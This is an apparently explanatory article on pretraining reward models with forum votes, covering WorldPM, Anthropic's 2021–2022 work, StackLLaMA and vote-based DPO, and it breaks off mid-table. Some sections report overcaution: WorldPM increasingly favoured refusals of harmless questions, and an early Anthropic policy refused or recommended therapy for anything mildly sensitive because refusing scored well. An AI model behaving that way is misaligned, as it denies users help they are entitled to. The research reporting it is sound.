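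By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that preference models that output a single score improved only marginally with size, even at 70 billion parameters. Models that write out their judgments improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Several of the paper's benchmarks record human preferences, including some about creative writing, so the single-score result is closer to WorldPM's flat results on subjective tests than to its gains on objective ones.

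*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes that simply accumulating preference pairs is not enough to guarantee improvement. It trained models on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, separately and combined, and none matched the results from its own curated mixture. WorldPM's pairs all came from one forum with fairly consistent standards, which may be why adding more of them still helped on some tests.

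### The sudden drop in training loss

The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell gradually until about 12.6 million pairs, more than four-fifths of the way through the run, when it dropped abruptly. The gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights, spiked at the same time and then quickly settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and infer that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences.

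One run can't support that inference, because several ordinary causes could produce the same curve. The data might have changed at that point, for example to a stretch of easier pairs. The model used each pair only once, but one answer can appear in several pairs, so remembering earlier answers could also lower the loss. Or a single unusual batch could have produced a large update that happened to help.

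Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help distinguish some of these explanations. If the drop moved with a particular block of data, that block would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 12.6 million pairs, the amount of training would be the more likely cause. A simpler check would compare the model just before and after the drop on pairs held out from training, since a better representation should help on those too.

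Qwen has published the finished model, so outsiders can run new tests on it, but they can't examine the drop without versions saved around that point. Versions saved at 10 and 15 million pairs would not be enough, because any difference between them could come from the 5 million pairs in between.

### How reliance on length declined

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy early in training was 82% on pairs in which the longer answer had won and 57% on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. After that, only accuracy on the second group rose, by a similar amount each time the training data doubled.

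Even the early model used more than length, because a model that always picked the longer answer would be right on 100% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and 0% of the rest. But the early model chose longer answers too often. If voters prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs, a model that is right on 82% of those pairs and 57% of the rest would choose the longer answer in about 64% of all pairs. If the lower accuracy rose to 70%, that share would fall to about 59%.

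The researchers measured the same thing with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. They recorded which answer was longer, which one voters preferred and which one the model scored higher. The model's choices always correlated more strongly with length than the voters' did, but the model's correlation tended to weaken as it grew or trained on more data. Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, showed the same pattern with weaker correlations.

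Part of this excess is to be expected from any model that has learned too little. If length were the only clue and longer answers won 55% of the time, the most accurate strategy would be to choose the longer answer every time. The model's scores could still be sensible, with a small gap between the two answers that reflects the 55%. A high phi coefficient therefore doesn't prove that the model gives length too much weight, because the model may not yet have learned better predictors.

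In either case, the decline is encouraging for preference pretraining, because it happened without anyone removing the long answers or correcting the votes for length.

### Style control

Wang and colleagues used this decline to explain the flat subjective results. If a test's judges prefer long, heavily formatted responses, a preference model will do worse on that test as its ratings depend less on length, even if it gets better at judging content. To separate the two effects, they used style control, a statistical correction for length and formatting that they adapted from Chatbot Arena.

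The correction starts with four measurements of each response: its length in tokens and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each measurement, the style difference between two responses is

(value for A − value for B) / (value for A + value for B)

A response of 300 tokens compared with one of 200 gives a length difference of 0.2. The researchers put the four differences on a common scale and combined them with the preference model's score gap:

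corrected gap = α × (score gap) + β × (style differences)

Each of the four differences has its own β. The researchers chose the α and βs that made the test's own labels most probable, then calculated the loss from the corrected gap. The correction thus adds the judges' taste in style to the model's prediction. If the judges like long responses, the correction greatly improves the result of a model whose scores don't depend on length, but does little for one that already scores long responses higher. The comparison between models then depends mainly on things other than style.

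A correction for style cannot completely separate style from quality. A longer response may be better because it covers a step that the shorter one omits, and the correction would attribute that advantage to length. It also does not account for other influences, such as emotional tone and cultural expectations.

Style control made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 tests, and length mattered more than formatting. It also mattered more as model size and training data increased, as expected if the models were losing a preference for length that the judges retained. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well on the subjective tests before style control, but the larger model did better overall after it, though still slightly behind on GPT-4's judgments.

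HelpSteer2 also supports this. Its annotators rated responses on five qualities, including verbosity and complexity, both closely tied to length. WorldPM's losses on those two rose during training, so its scores came to agree less with the annotators' ratings of how wordy or complex a response was.

### What style leaves unexplained

The account explains why a larger model may look no better on subjective tests, but not why more data did not help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even after style control, the losses did not improve with further training. Performance on the three tests levelled off at around 3 million pairs, a fifth of the total.

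HelpSteer2 is harder to explain this way. Loss on it also failed to fall, but style control barely changed the results, which the researchers attribute to careful annotation. If style has little influence on that test, a declining preference for length can't be what held the model back.

Growing overconfidence is an unlikely alternative explanation, at least if it is uniform, because the curves stayed flat under style control, which also rescales the score gaps through α and so removes any uniform excess of confidence. Overconfidence can raise the loss even when the rankings stay the same. Suppose a model ranks 60% of pairs correctly. If every score gap is 1, its average loss is 0.71, and if every gap widens to 2, the loss rises to 0.93. Training on vote totals encourages wide gaps, because a modest majority among readers can produce a near-certain winner.

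The models also had not reached the limit set by disagreement among people. On PPE-Human, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 million Stack Exchange pairs reached 63.1%, while Athene-70B, one of the models used in the filtering experiments, reached 66.4%. The difference is small, but it shows that the test still contained preferences a model could learn.

Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the judges in these tests disagree about more than style. They also show that some of the test labels are poor. In one Chatbot Arena pair, a user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The answer is no, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user preferred a response with a false proof that the answer is yes. WorldPM scored that response −1.84 and the response with the counterexample 0.76, a gap that implies 93% confidence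 in the correct answer. The test treats the user's choice as right, so this pair added 2.67 to the total loss.

In a less clear-cut example, a user asked for concise code to copy the text of a link and preferred a short script that could not work to a longer one that did. WorldPM scored the working script higher. The user may have missed the error or cared more about brevity. Three selected examples can't show how common bad labels are, and bad labels alone would not explain the HelpSteer2 result, since several annotators had to agree on those labels.

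The flat results on subjective tests matter because these tests cover tasks whose answers no program can check, which is where developers most need preference models. Wang and colleagues conclude that better ways of collecting and modelling judgments will contribute more to progress on subjective preferences than additional pretraining data will.

### Growing caution towards harmless questions

Some harmless questions look dangerous because of a word or topic, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a process or a player asks which weapon works best in a game. A good preference model should score a helpful answer above a refusal in these cases, and do the opposite when a request is harmful.

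Wang and colleagues found that forum training improved these two abilities unequally. The loss on truly harmful requests fell and then levelled off, while the loss on harmless requests that looked harmful rose in the later stages of training. On RMB's harmlessness test, which mixes both kinds of request, the loss fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, levelled off for the 7-billion one and rose for the 72-billion one. Accuracy on several safety tests also declined late in training, so overconfidence alone can't explain the rising loss.

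A single safety score could hide this. On RewardBench's safety section, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models both rose above 90% accuracy and then leveled off.

The researchers suggest that answers to innocent questions can still help someone do harm, since knowledge about weapons in a game may transfer to real ones. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain how a model would learn caution from votes on programming and mathematics answers. A more likely source may be a familiar kind of Stack Exchange answer, which tells the asker not to do what they proposed and recommends something safer. If voters reward such answers, a preference model could learn to favour warnings and then favour refusals too. Researchers could test this by checking how often such answers win votes, then removing the pairs that contain them and retraining.

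## Fine-tuning the pretrained model on human comparisons

After preference pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on comparisons made for its intended use. To measure the benefit of preference pretraining, researchers train only one of two copies of a language model on forum pairs, give both the same fine-tuning, and compare their accuracy on new pairs.

### What changes at this stage

Fine-tuning keeps the pairwise loss but uses much smaller datasets and batches. The 2021 experiments also used a lower learning rate. Wang and colleagues reduced the batch size from about 10,000 pairs to 512, and to 128 for their smallest dataset, which has about 7,000 pairs, fewer than a single pretraining batch.

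Developers with few comparisons may want to train on them more than once, but practice varies. Askell and colleagues trained on their moral-judgment data four times because this improved accuracy, but on their other fine-tuning data only once. Wang and colleagues made at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when preference models were trained on the same data a second time, which it attributes to memorization. Checking held-out pairs during training, as Wang and colleagues did, guards against this.

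### The first measurements

The 2021 experiments tested preference pretraining on summaries, HellaSwag and the five Ethics tests. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on the mixture of all three public sources significantly raised the average accuracy of models above about 1 billion parameters, but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Each source also helped when used alone.

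Askell and colleagues did not establish why small models failed to benefit. The small models may have learned mostly superficial cues from the votes, such as length. The summaries may also account for part of the threshold. On that dataset, Anthropic's later preference models with fewer than a few hundred million parameters behaved very differently from those with more than a few billion, perhaps because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

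Part of the gain at 500 pairs probably comes from the preference-pretrained model starting with a score layer that already works. The baseline, which had no preference pretraining, had to train a new one in about 16 small updates. Both models used the same learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap a higher rate would have closed for the baseline.

The scoring can also make a gain look larger. In three of the Ethics tests, a model gets credit for a group of related items only if it judges all of them correctly. If its accuracy on single items rose from 80% to 85% and its errors were independent, its accuracy on groups of four would rise from 41% to 52%.

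In this set, only the summaries are competing responses that people ranked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forum training transfers to unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence of how much it helps with an assistant's replies.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless models

Anthropic applied the same method to assistant replies the following year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers held conversations with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers asked for help and chose the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the worse one. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference, leaving about 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness.

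Every preference model in the study went through preference pretraining on the 2021 mixture, so the results can't show what the stage added. They do show how the models responded to the comparisons that followed. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted this rough formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of comparisons and log is the natural logarithm. Doubling the comparisons adds about 1 percentage point to accuracy, and doubling the parameters adds about half a point. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 67.4% with 5,000 comparisons and 71.5% with 80,000.

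The choice of comparisons also determined which qualities the models rewarded. A preference model trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. All the models had first been trained on the same forum pairs, so any general measure of quality they learned in preference pretraining did not survive one-sided fine-tuning. Models trained on both kinds of comparison learned to judge both qualities, and the larger models' results depended less on the exact proportions.

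On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the fine-tuned preference model scored 86%, compared with an average of 75% for people. In each of its three most confident errors, it preferred a thorough but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In one example, the answer it preferred gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270, which is the number needed to win.

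Bai and colleagues suggest that the model erred because people had written the bad answer, while it had trained only on responses from language models. That is true of the fine-tuning data, but the model had earlier trained on millions of forum answers written by people. Fine-tuning may have weakened what it learned from them. The model may also have learned little from forum votes about admissions of ignorance, since people who don't know the answer usually don't post.

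Fine-tuning also gave the scores a useful scale. Each comparison records one person's choice, so training on comparisons avoids the overly wide score gaps that vote totals tend to produce. The models fine-tuned on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated, and those fine-tuned on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident.

### WorldPM on three larger datasets

Wang and colleagues ran the comparison that the 2022 study lacked, using three fine-tuning datasets:

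- HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs. The researchers used only its helpfulness ratings.
- UltraFeedback has four responses to each question, which the researchers divided into two separate pairs, for a total of about 100,000.
- RLHFlow is a collection of about 800,000 pairs, according to the researchers. The file they link to has "80K" in its name, so the size is worth checking before relying on it.

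The paper describes all three as human preference datasets, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. The UltraFeedback results therefore show how pretraining on forum data combines with fine-tuning on AI judgments.

The table gives accuracy for the 72-billion-parameter model, first without and then with WorldPM pretraining, after the correction for length and formatting.

| Test | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
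|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench code | 60.75 → 69.30 | 67.32 → 70.18 | 72.15 → 73.46 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 72.78 → 77.69 | 73.72 → 77.79 | 87.81 → 86.20 |
| PPE-Human (Chatbot Arena choices) | 64.76 → 66.68 | 65.12 → 66.94 | 68.14 → 68.93 |
| OffsetBias (polished but flawed responses) | 83.14 → 89.76 | 87.29 → 88.05 | 87.89 → 87.47 |
| RMB harmlessness | 69.42 → 70.34 | 69.57 → 68.43 | 60.47 → 59.96 |

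Pretraining raised accuracy on 17 of the 18 tests after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, on 12 after UltraFeedback and on 11 after RLHFlow. Averaging the published results by type of test shows the pattern more clearly. These are the average changes in percentage points:

| Tests | 7B, HelpSteer2 | 7B, UltraFeedback | 7B, RLHFlow | 72B, HelpSteer2 | 72B, UltraFeedback | 72B, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
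| Objective (8) | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3) | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety (4) | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| All 18 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

Wang and colleagues say that the larger model gained more on objective tests. That is true for HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, but on RLHFlow the smaller model gained about twice as much. The 2021 finding that larger models benefit more therefore seems to apply when comparisons are scarce. With hundreds of thousands of comparisons, a 72-billion-parameter model may be able to learn most of what it would have learned from the forum pairs.

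On the eight objective tests, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% after WorldPM pretraining and fine-tuning on the 7,000 pairs of HelpSteer2. Without WorldPM, it averaged 72.2% after fine-tuning on the 100,000 pairs of UltraFeedback and 78.1% after RLHFlow, the largest collection. WorldPM's free forum votes plus the small, carefully made HelpSteer2 thus did better than UltraFeedback, which has AI labels and is fourteen times as large as HelpSteer2, but worse than RLHFlow. Because the datasets differ in subject matter and quality as well as size, these results don't show how many comparisons a given number of votes can replace.

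The gains on subjective tests are small but notable, because more forum training alone had not improved results on such tests. Predictions of Chatbot Arena users' choices improved in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues infer that WorldPM had learned something useful about subjective quality that showed only after fine-tuning.

Safety results depended far more on the fine-tuning data than on pretraining. For the 72-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on RLHFlow instead of HelpSteer2 lowered accuracy on RMB's harmlessness test by about 9 points, while WorldPM pretraining raised or lowered it by about 1 point. The researchers suggest that WorldPM's growing caution towards harmless questions may explain the mixed results.

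### Reading the percentages

Wang and colleagues report relative gains. They say that fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 improved accuracy on RM-Bench code by 14.08%, which is a rise of 8.55 percentage points, from 60.75% to 69.30%. Their summary mentions gains of more than 5% on many tests. For the 72-billion-parameter model, 11 of the 54 comparisons show a relative gain of more than 5%, and 5 show a gain of more than 5 percentage points.

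Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because some of the tests are short and the results have no margins of error. The published accuracies on RM-Bench code all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 456 pairs. On that basis, the gain after HelpSteer2 is 39 pairs, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the gain after RLHFlow is only 6. By the same reasoning, the fall on RM-Bench mathematics is 17 pairs out of 1,058. On RM-Bench's chat test, a fall of 1.16 points is 3 pairs out of 258. Repeating the fine-tuning with the pairs in a different order would show whether differences this small persist.

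### The gain without style control

Correcting for length and formatting hides part of the benefit. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the adversarial tests after HelpSteer2, without and with WorldPM:

| Test | Uncorrected scores | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench chat-hard | 62.50 → 74.89 | 81.25 → 83.99 |
| RM-Bench chat | 51.94 → 65.12 | 78.29 → 82.17 |
| OffsetBias | 63.76 → 82.40 | 78.87 → 86.60 |

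Without WorldPM pretraining, the fine-tuned model was barely better than guessing on RM-Bench chat, apparently because style influenced its scores too much. Pretraining reduced that influence in the model itself. Style control largely corrects for it afterwards, which makes the model without pretraining look better.

Style control is useful for studying what a model has learned about content. But developers who use a preference model to steer a policy normally use its uncorrected scores, so the uncorrected results are a better guide to the practical benefit. In those results, the gain also lasts longer for the smaller model. After fine-tuning on RLHFlow, WorldPM still raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the three tests by 4 to 10 points. The larger model gained little or lost accuracy on these tests after fine-tuning on either UltraFeedback or RLHFlow, with or without the correction.

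### How much pretraining is enough

Wang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback to fine-tune checkpoints of the 72-billion-parameter model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million forum pairs. Most of the gain came by 5 million pairs. After that, average accuracy on PPE's objective tests rose fairly consistently with more pretraining. Scores on two subjective tests of responses chosen by the preference models fluctuated more, but generally improved with more pretraining too.

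Diminishing returns of this kind are normal when each doubling of the data brings a similar improvement. Going from 5 to 15 million pairs is only about one and a half doublings, while going from 100,000 to 5 million is more than five. The experiment didn't test fewer than 5 million pairs, so it can't show how few would be enough. As few as 1.1 million Reddit pairs (2.2 million after binarization) improved the 2021 models, but on different tasks.

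### Why the gain shrinks

A model that starts without forum training can learn many of the same things from the human comparisons, such as that a relevant answer is better than an irrelevant one. The forum pairs can therefore add less as the number of human comparisons grows.

The 2022 formula can illustrate this. Suppose that preference pretraining is worth 20,000 extra comparisons, a number chosen only for the example:

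| Comparisons collected | Equivalent total with pretraining | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20,500 | 5.6 points |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 2.4 points |
| 50,000 | 70,000 | 0.5 points |
| 500,000 | 520,000 | Less than 0.1 points |

If pretraining instead made every comparison three times as informative, the gain would be 1.6 points at every dataset size. The measured gains shrink as the data grows, which looks more like a fixed head start. The size of that head start can't be estimated from the example, because the formula comes from models that had all been through preference pretraining.

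Fine-tuning can also overwrite what the model learned from forums. Two passes through RLHFlow take about 3,100 updates, twice as many as WorldPM's entire pretraining. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on both OffsetBias and RM-Bench's chat test. After fine-tuning on RLHFlow, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% and 84.5%, close to the scores of versions trained without forum pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that further training easily disrupts the simple features these tests rely on.

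Neither explanation accounts for differences between the datasets. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the smaller gains on RLHFlow to its high quality, but their experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of size. Fine-tuning on random samples of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 pairs from RLHFlow would separate the two.

### Planning for 5,000 or 500,000 comparisons

A team with 5,000 comparisons of assistant responses should start from a forum-pretrained model. The closest evidence comes from HelpSteer2, where WorldPM raised average accuracy by about 3 points and accuracy on some coding tests by more than 8. Going by the slope of the 2022 formula, gaining 3 points by adding data would take roughly seven times as many comparisons. This estimate is rough because the formula describes accuracy on pairs like those used in fine-tuning, while WorldPM's tests came from other sources.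 The team doesn't need to collect millions of votes, since Qwen has published WorldPM-72B. For models below about 1 billion parameters, the 2021 results give little reason to expect a gain.

With 500,000 comparisons, the average gain is likely to be around 1 point or less, and some abilities may get slightly worse. Preference pretraining is then optional, and a team considering it should test it on held-out pairs from its own application, because the benefit varies so much by subject. Forum pairs may still help if the comparisons cover a narrow field and the preference model must also judge other kinds of response, but neither the 2021 experiments nor WorldPM's tested this directly.

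### Use in later models

Wang and colleagues, who built WorldPM, give the clearest report of this stage in a developer's own training. In an experiment, they added WorldPM to Qwen's internal RLHF process and compared two 72-billion-parameter preference models trained on in-house data, one of which started from WorldPM. They don't say which released models, if any, used the result.

According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data for their models, Meta trained its first preference models for Llama 2 (2023) on public datasets while it collected its own comparisons. These datasets included SHP and Stack Exchange, which are based on forum votes. Meta then used a mixture of public and in-house data. The survey found no such information about preference model training data in Meta's follow-up work.

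*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, lists 82,000 pairs for its preference model. They include HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and pairs whose worse response was made convincing by having a stronger language model answer a slightly altered question. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that processes images and text, describes using human ratings and some synthetic pairs. People rated several responses at a time, after existing preference models suggested rankings.

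*Command A* comes closest to the two-stage design. Cohere trained its preference model first on about 4 million "lower quality" samples, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. But an ensemble of preference models relabelled the larger set, so its labels no longer recorded people's votes, even if some of the texts came from forums. The smaller set combined human preferences with model judgments, and Cohere moved examples to the larger set when the human and model judgments disagreed.

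Research on preference models has also kept the two stages but replaced the votes. *GRAM* (2025) starts with pairs of responses without preference labels, and *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* follows its label-free pretraining with human rankings of three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. These descriptions all date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what developers have done for models released in 2026.

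## Using the preference model to guide a language model

Developers can use a preference model to choose among a language model's responses, or to score responses during reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. They can also train the language model directly on ranked pairs, without a preference model.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model's weights stay the same, which makes the method stable and easy to repeat, so researchers often use it to compare preference models.

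Best-of-N sampling requires extra computation for every answer. At N = 64, the policy generates 64 responses, and 63 are discarded. The user also has to wait for all 64, because the system can't display the chosen response word by word until the preference model has scored them all.

Choosing the highest score changes which responses users see, even though the policy doesn't change. Researchers measure the change by the KL divergence. For each response the new procedure delivers, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is than under the original policy, and then average the results. The unit is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the conventional formula for best-of-N:

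divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

| N | Divergence in nats | Chosen response's score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 3.8 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Going from 1 response to 16 raises the expected score by 1.8 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 256 adds only 1.0 and requires sixteen times as many responses.

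Wang and colleagues tested WorldPM before any fine-tuning by using it to choose the best of 256 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responses to each prompt. Language models then judged the chosen responses on the Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval benchmarks. Results on Arena Hard improved until WorldPM had trained on about 10 million forum pairs. On Alpaca Eval, the 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM did best after only 0.6 million. The chosen responses became shorter as training continued, which suits Arena Hard because its judge is told to value concise answers. Alpaca Eval's judge is told only to pick the best output, and it tends to favour longer ones. The same preference model can therefore appear to improve or decline depending on the judge's instructions.

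They also used best-of-64 to compare fine-tuned preference models with and without WorldPM pretraining. These are the scores on Arena Hard, without and then with WorldPM:

| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 65.88 → 70.27 | 88.52 → 89.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 67.93 → 72.12 | 89.16 → 90.37 |
| RLHFlow | 72.41 → 74.62 | 90.41 → 90.82 |

Each preference model chose among responses from a policy of its own size, so the gains at 72 billion parameters may be smaller because the policy already scored near the top of the scale. Like the gains in accuracy, these gains were smallest with the largest fine-tuning dataset.

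### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning pays the cost of sampling during training, so that the finished policy needs to write only one response. The usual goal is to maximize

average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

The second term penalizes drift from the starting policy, which already writes fluent text. The weight β sets how much drift a given improvement in score can offset.

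The best possible policy for this goal multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If β is 0.5 and one response scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7.4. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A preference model trained on vote totals, which encourage wide gaps between scores, will therefore change the policy more than one trained on individual judgments unless the developer raises β.

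Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Wang and colleagues used, removes this difference in scale. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

normalized score = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.12, so the normalized scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely.

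Subtracting the mean suits preference models because their scores have no common zero across prompts. However, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. Scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give the same normalized scores as the example above, even though the preference model rates those four responses almost equally. On such prompts, the policy may mainly learn the preference model's random errors.

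### Anthropic's assistant, 2022

Bai and colleagues ran the whole sequence, from forum pretraining through human comparisons to reinforcement learning. They collected the comparisons in three waves, with better responses each time:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 52-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
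| Best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The final preference model was trained on data from all three waves. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from one wave to the next because two good responses are harder to tell apart than two of mixed quality.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers reused 137,000 prompts from the comparisons and had a language model write another 369,000. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can gain from a large change in a single update, with a penalty weight of only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. At that weight, the best possible policy would give almost all its probability to the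 highest-scoring responses, since a lead of 0.01 points would multiply a response's relative odds by about 22,000. The length of training must have limited the divergence more than the penalty did.

In the third wave, the researchers retrained the preference model and the policy roughly every week for about five weeks, using comparisons of the latest policies' responses. To test whether fresh comparisons helped, they trained two preference models on equal amounts of data, one from the first wave only and the other drawn equally from all three, and then trained a policy with each. Crowd workers preferred the policy based on the mixture. In a separate test, crowd workers chose the assistant's responses over those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn against assuming the same result in real use.

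In an earlier version, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The researchers traced this to their harmlessness data, in which workers had picked the more harmful of two responses. The preference model had learned from this data what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and policies could easily score well by refusing. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

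The preference model also overestimated the policy's progress. The researchers converted its scores into predicted win rates and found that crowd workers comparing versions of the policy saw less improvement than those rates implied. Much of the difference arose because the preference model had scored single replies to conversations written by other models, whereas the workers talked with the policy from the start. The rest seemed to come from errors in the preference model itself.

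### StackLLaMA, 2023

StackLLaMA, a demonstration by the AI company Hugging Face, used forum votes instead of collecting comparisons for the project. According to its guide, *StackLlama*, this was because collecting human feedback is expensive and complex.

Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes three steps, all based on Stack Exchange data:

1. Fine-tune a LLaMA model from Meta on questions and answers for a few thousand updates, so that it learns to answer questions.
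2. Train a preference model on 100,000 pairs of answers with the pairwise loss, using the votes to decide which answer is better. Hold out another 50,000 pairs for evaluation.
3. Have the fine-tuned model answer questions, score the answers and update the model with PPO.

The developers wanted the recipe to run on modest hardware. Ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter model takes at least 70 gigabytes of memory for the weights and optimizer state alone. They reduced this by storing the original weights in 8 bits each and using low-rank adaptation, which leaves those weights unchanged and trains small added layers. The policy and its starting version could then share one copy of the original weights.

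The preference model was trained on less than 2% as many Stack Exchange pairs as Askell and colleagues used in 2021, with no second stage of training on human comparisons. It didn't need to generalize far beyond its training data, because the questions used in reinforcement learning came from the same network of sites as the votes. Hugging Face published this recipe without an accuracy figure or an account of failures. Even high accuracy on held-out pairs would show only that the model could predict Stack Exchange votes, not that its scores remained reliable once the policy had been trained to raise them.

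The recipe also centres the scores differently from GRPO. It subtracts one fixed number from every score, while GRPO subtracts each prompt's average score.

### WorldPM in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether forum pretraining improves the final policy. They trained two 72-billion-parameter preference models on in-house data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with GRPO.

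| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (in-house) | 56.63 | 64.51 | +7.88 |
| Instruction following (in-house) | 61.19 | 66.22 | +5.03 |
| Creative writing (in-house) | 73.52 | 78.07 | +4.55 |
| Mathematics (in-house) | 60.06 | 62.37 | +2.31 |
| Open questions (in-house) | 70.32 | 71.42 | +1.10 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 | +2.07 |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.90 | 91.04 | +0.14 |
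| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 | +0.06 |

In their summary, the researchers claim gains of 4% to 8% on the in-house tests. Measured in percentage points, the gains on three of the five tests fall within that range, while those on mathematics and open questions were smaller.

All eight results improved, which would be unlikely if forum pretraining had no effect and the tests were independent. But they all come from one pair of training runs, and reinforcement learning can give different results when repeated, so the size of each gain is uncertain. The in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method, in which a language model judges the responses, so the gain on code may come from clearer or more complete answers as well as from more programs that work.

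The gain in creative writing is the most interesting result for preference pretraining. More forum data had not improved WorldPM's own results on subjective tests, but the judge preferred the responses of a policy trained using WorldPM. Training on the in-house comparisons may have helped the preference model apply what it had learned from the forum, as seems to have happened in the fine-tuning experiments.

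### Training directly on vote pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the preference model with a calculation based on the policy's own probabilities. The best policy in reinforcement learning multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/β), so the scores can be recovered by working backwards:

score = β × log(policy's probability / starting policy's probability) + a constant for the prompt

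In a ranked pair, both responses answer the same prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant. The pairwise loss, applied to the remaining difference, can then train the policy directly. Raising the better response's probability and lowering the worse one's reduces this loss. The method doesn't require generating new responses during training.

Its weakness is that when a single label ranks A above B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so the policy can drift ever further from its starting point.

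*VPO* deals with this by using the vote counts to set a target for each pair. If the two responses have v1 and v2 votes, the target probability that the first is better is

target = (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c)

The constant c acts like c extra votes for each side and pulls small vote counts towards 50%. The researchers set it to 1. The policy then trains on both possible outcomes of the comparison, weighted by the target:

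loss = target × log(1 + exp(−gap)) + (1 − target) × log(1 + exp(gap))

The gap is the first response's score minus the second's. The loss is lowest when the gap equals log((v1 + c)/(v2 + c)), so each pair now has a finite target for the gap.

One example comes from a Reddit post by someone who had halved the sugar in a cheesecake and wondered whether other people did the same. Four of the comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. With c = 1, the targets are:

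| Votes | Target probability | Best score gap | Target under an ordinary label |
|---|---|---|---|
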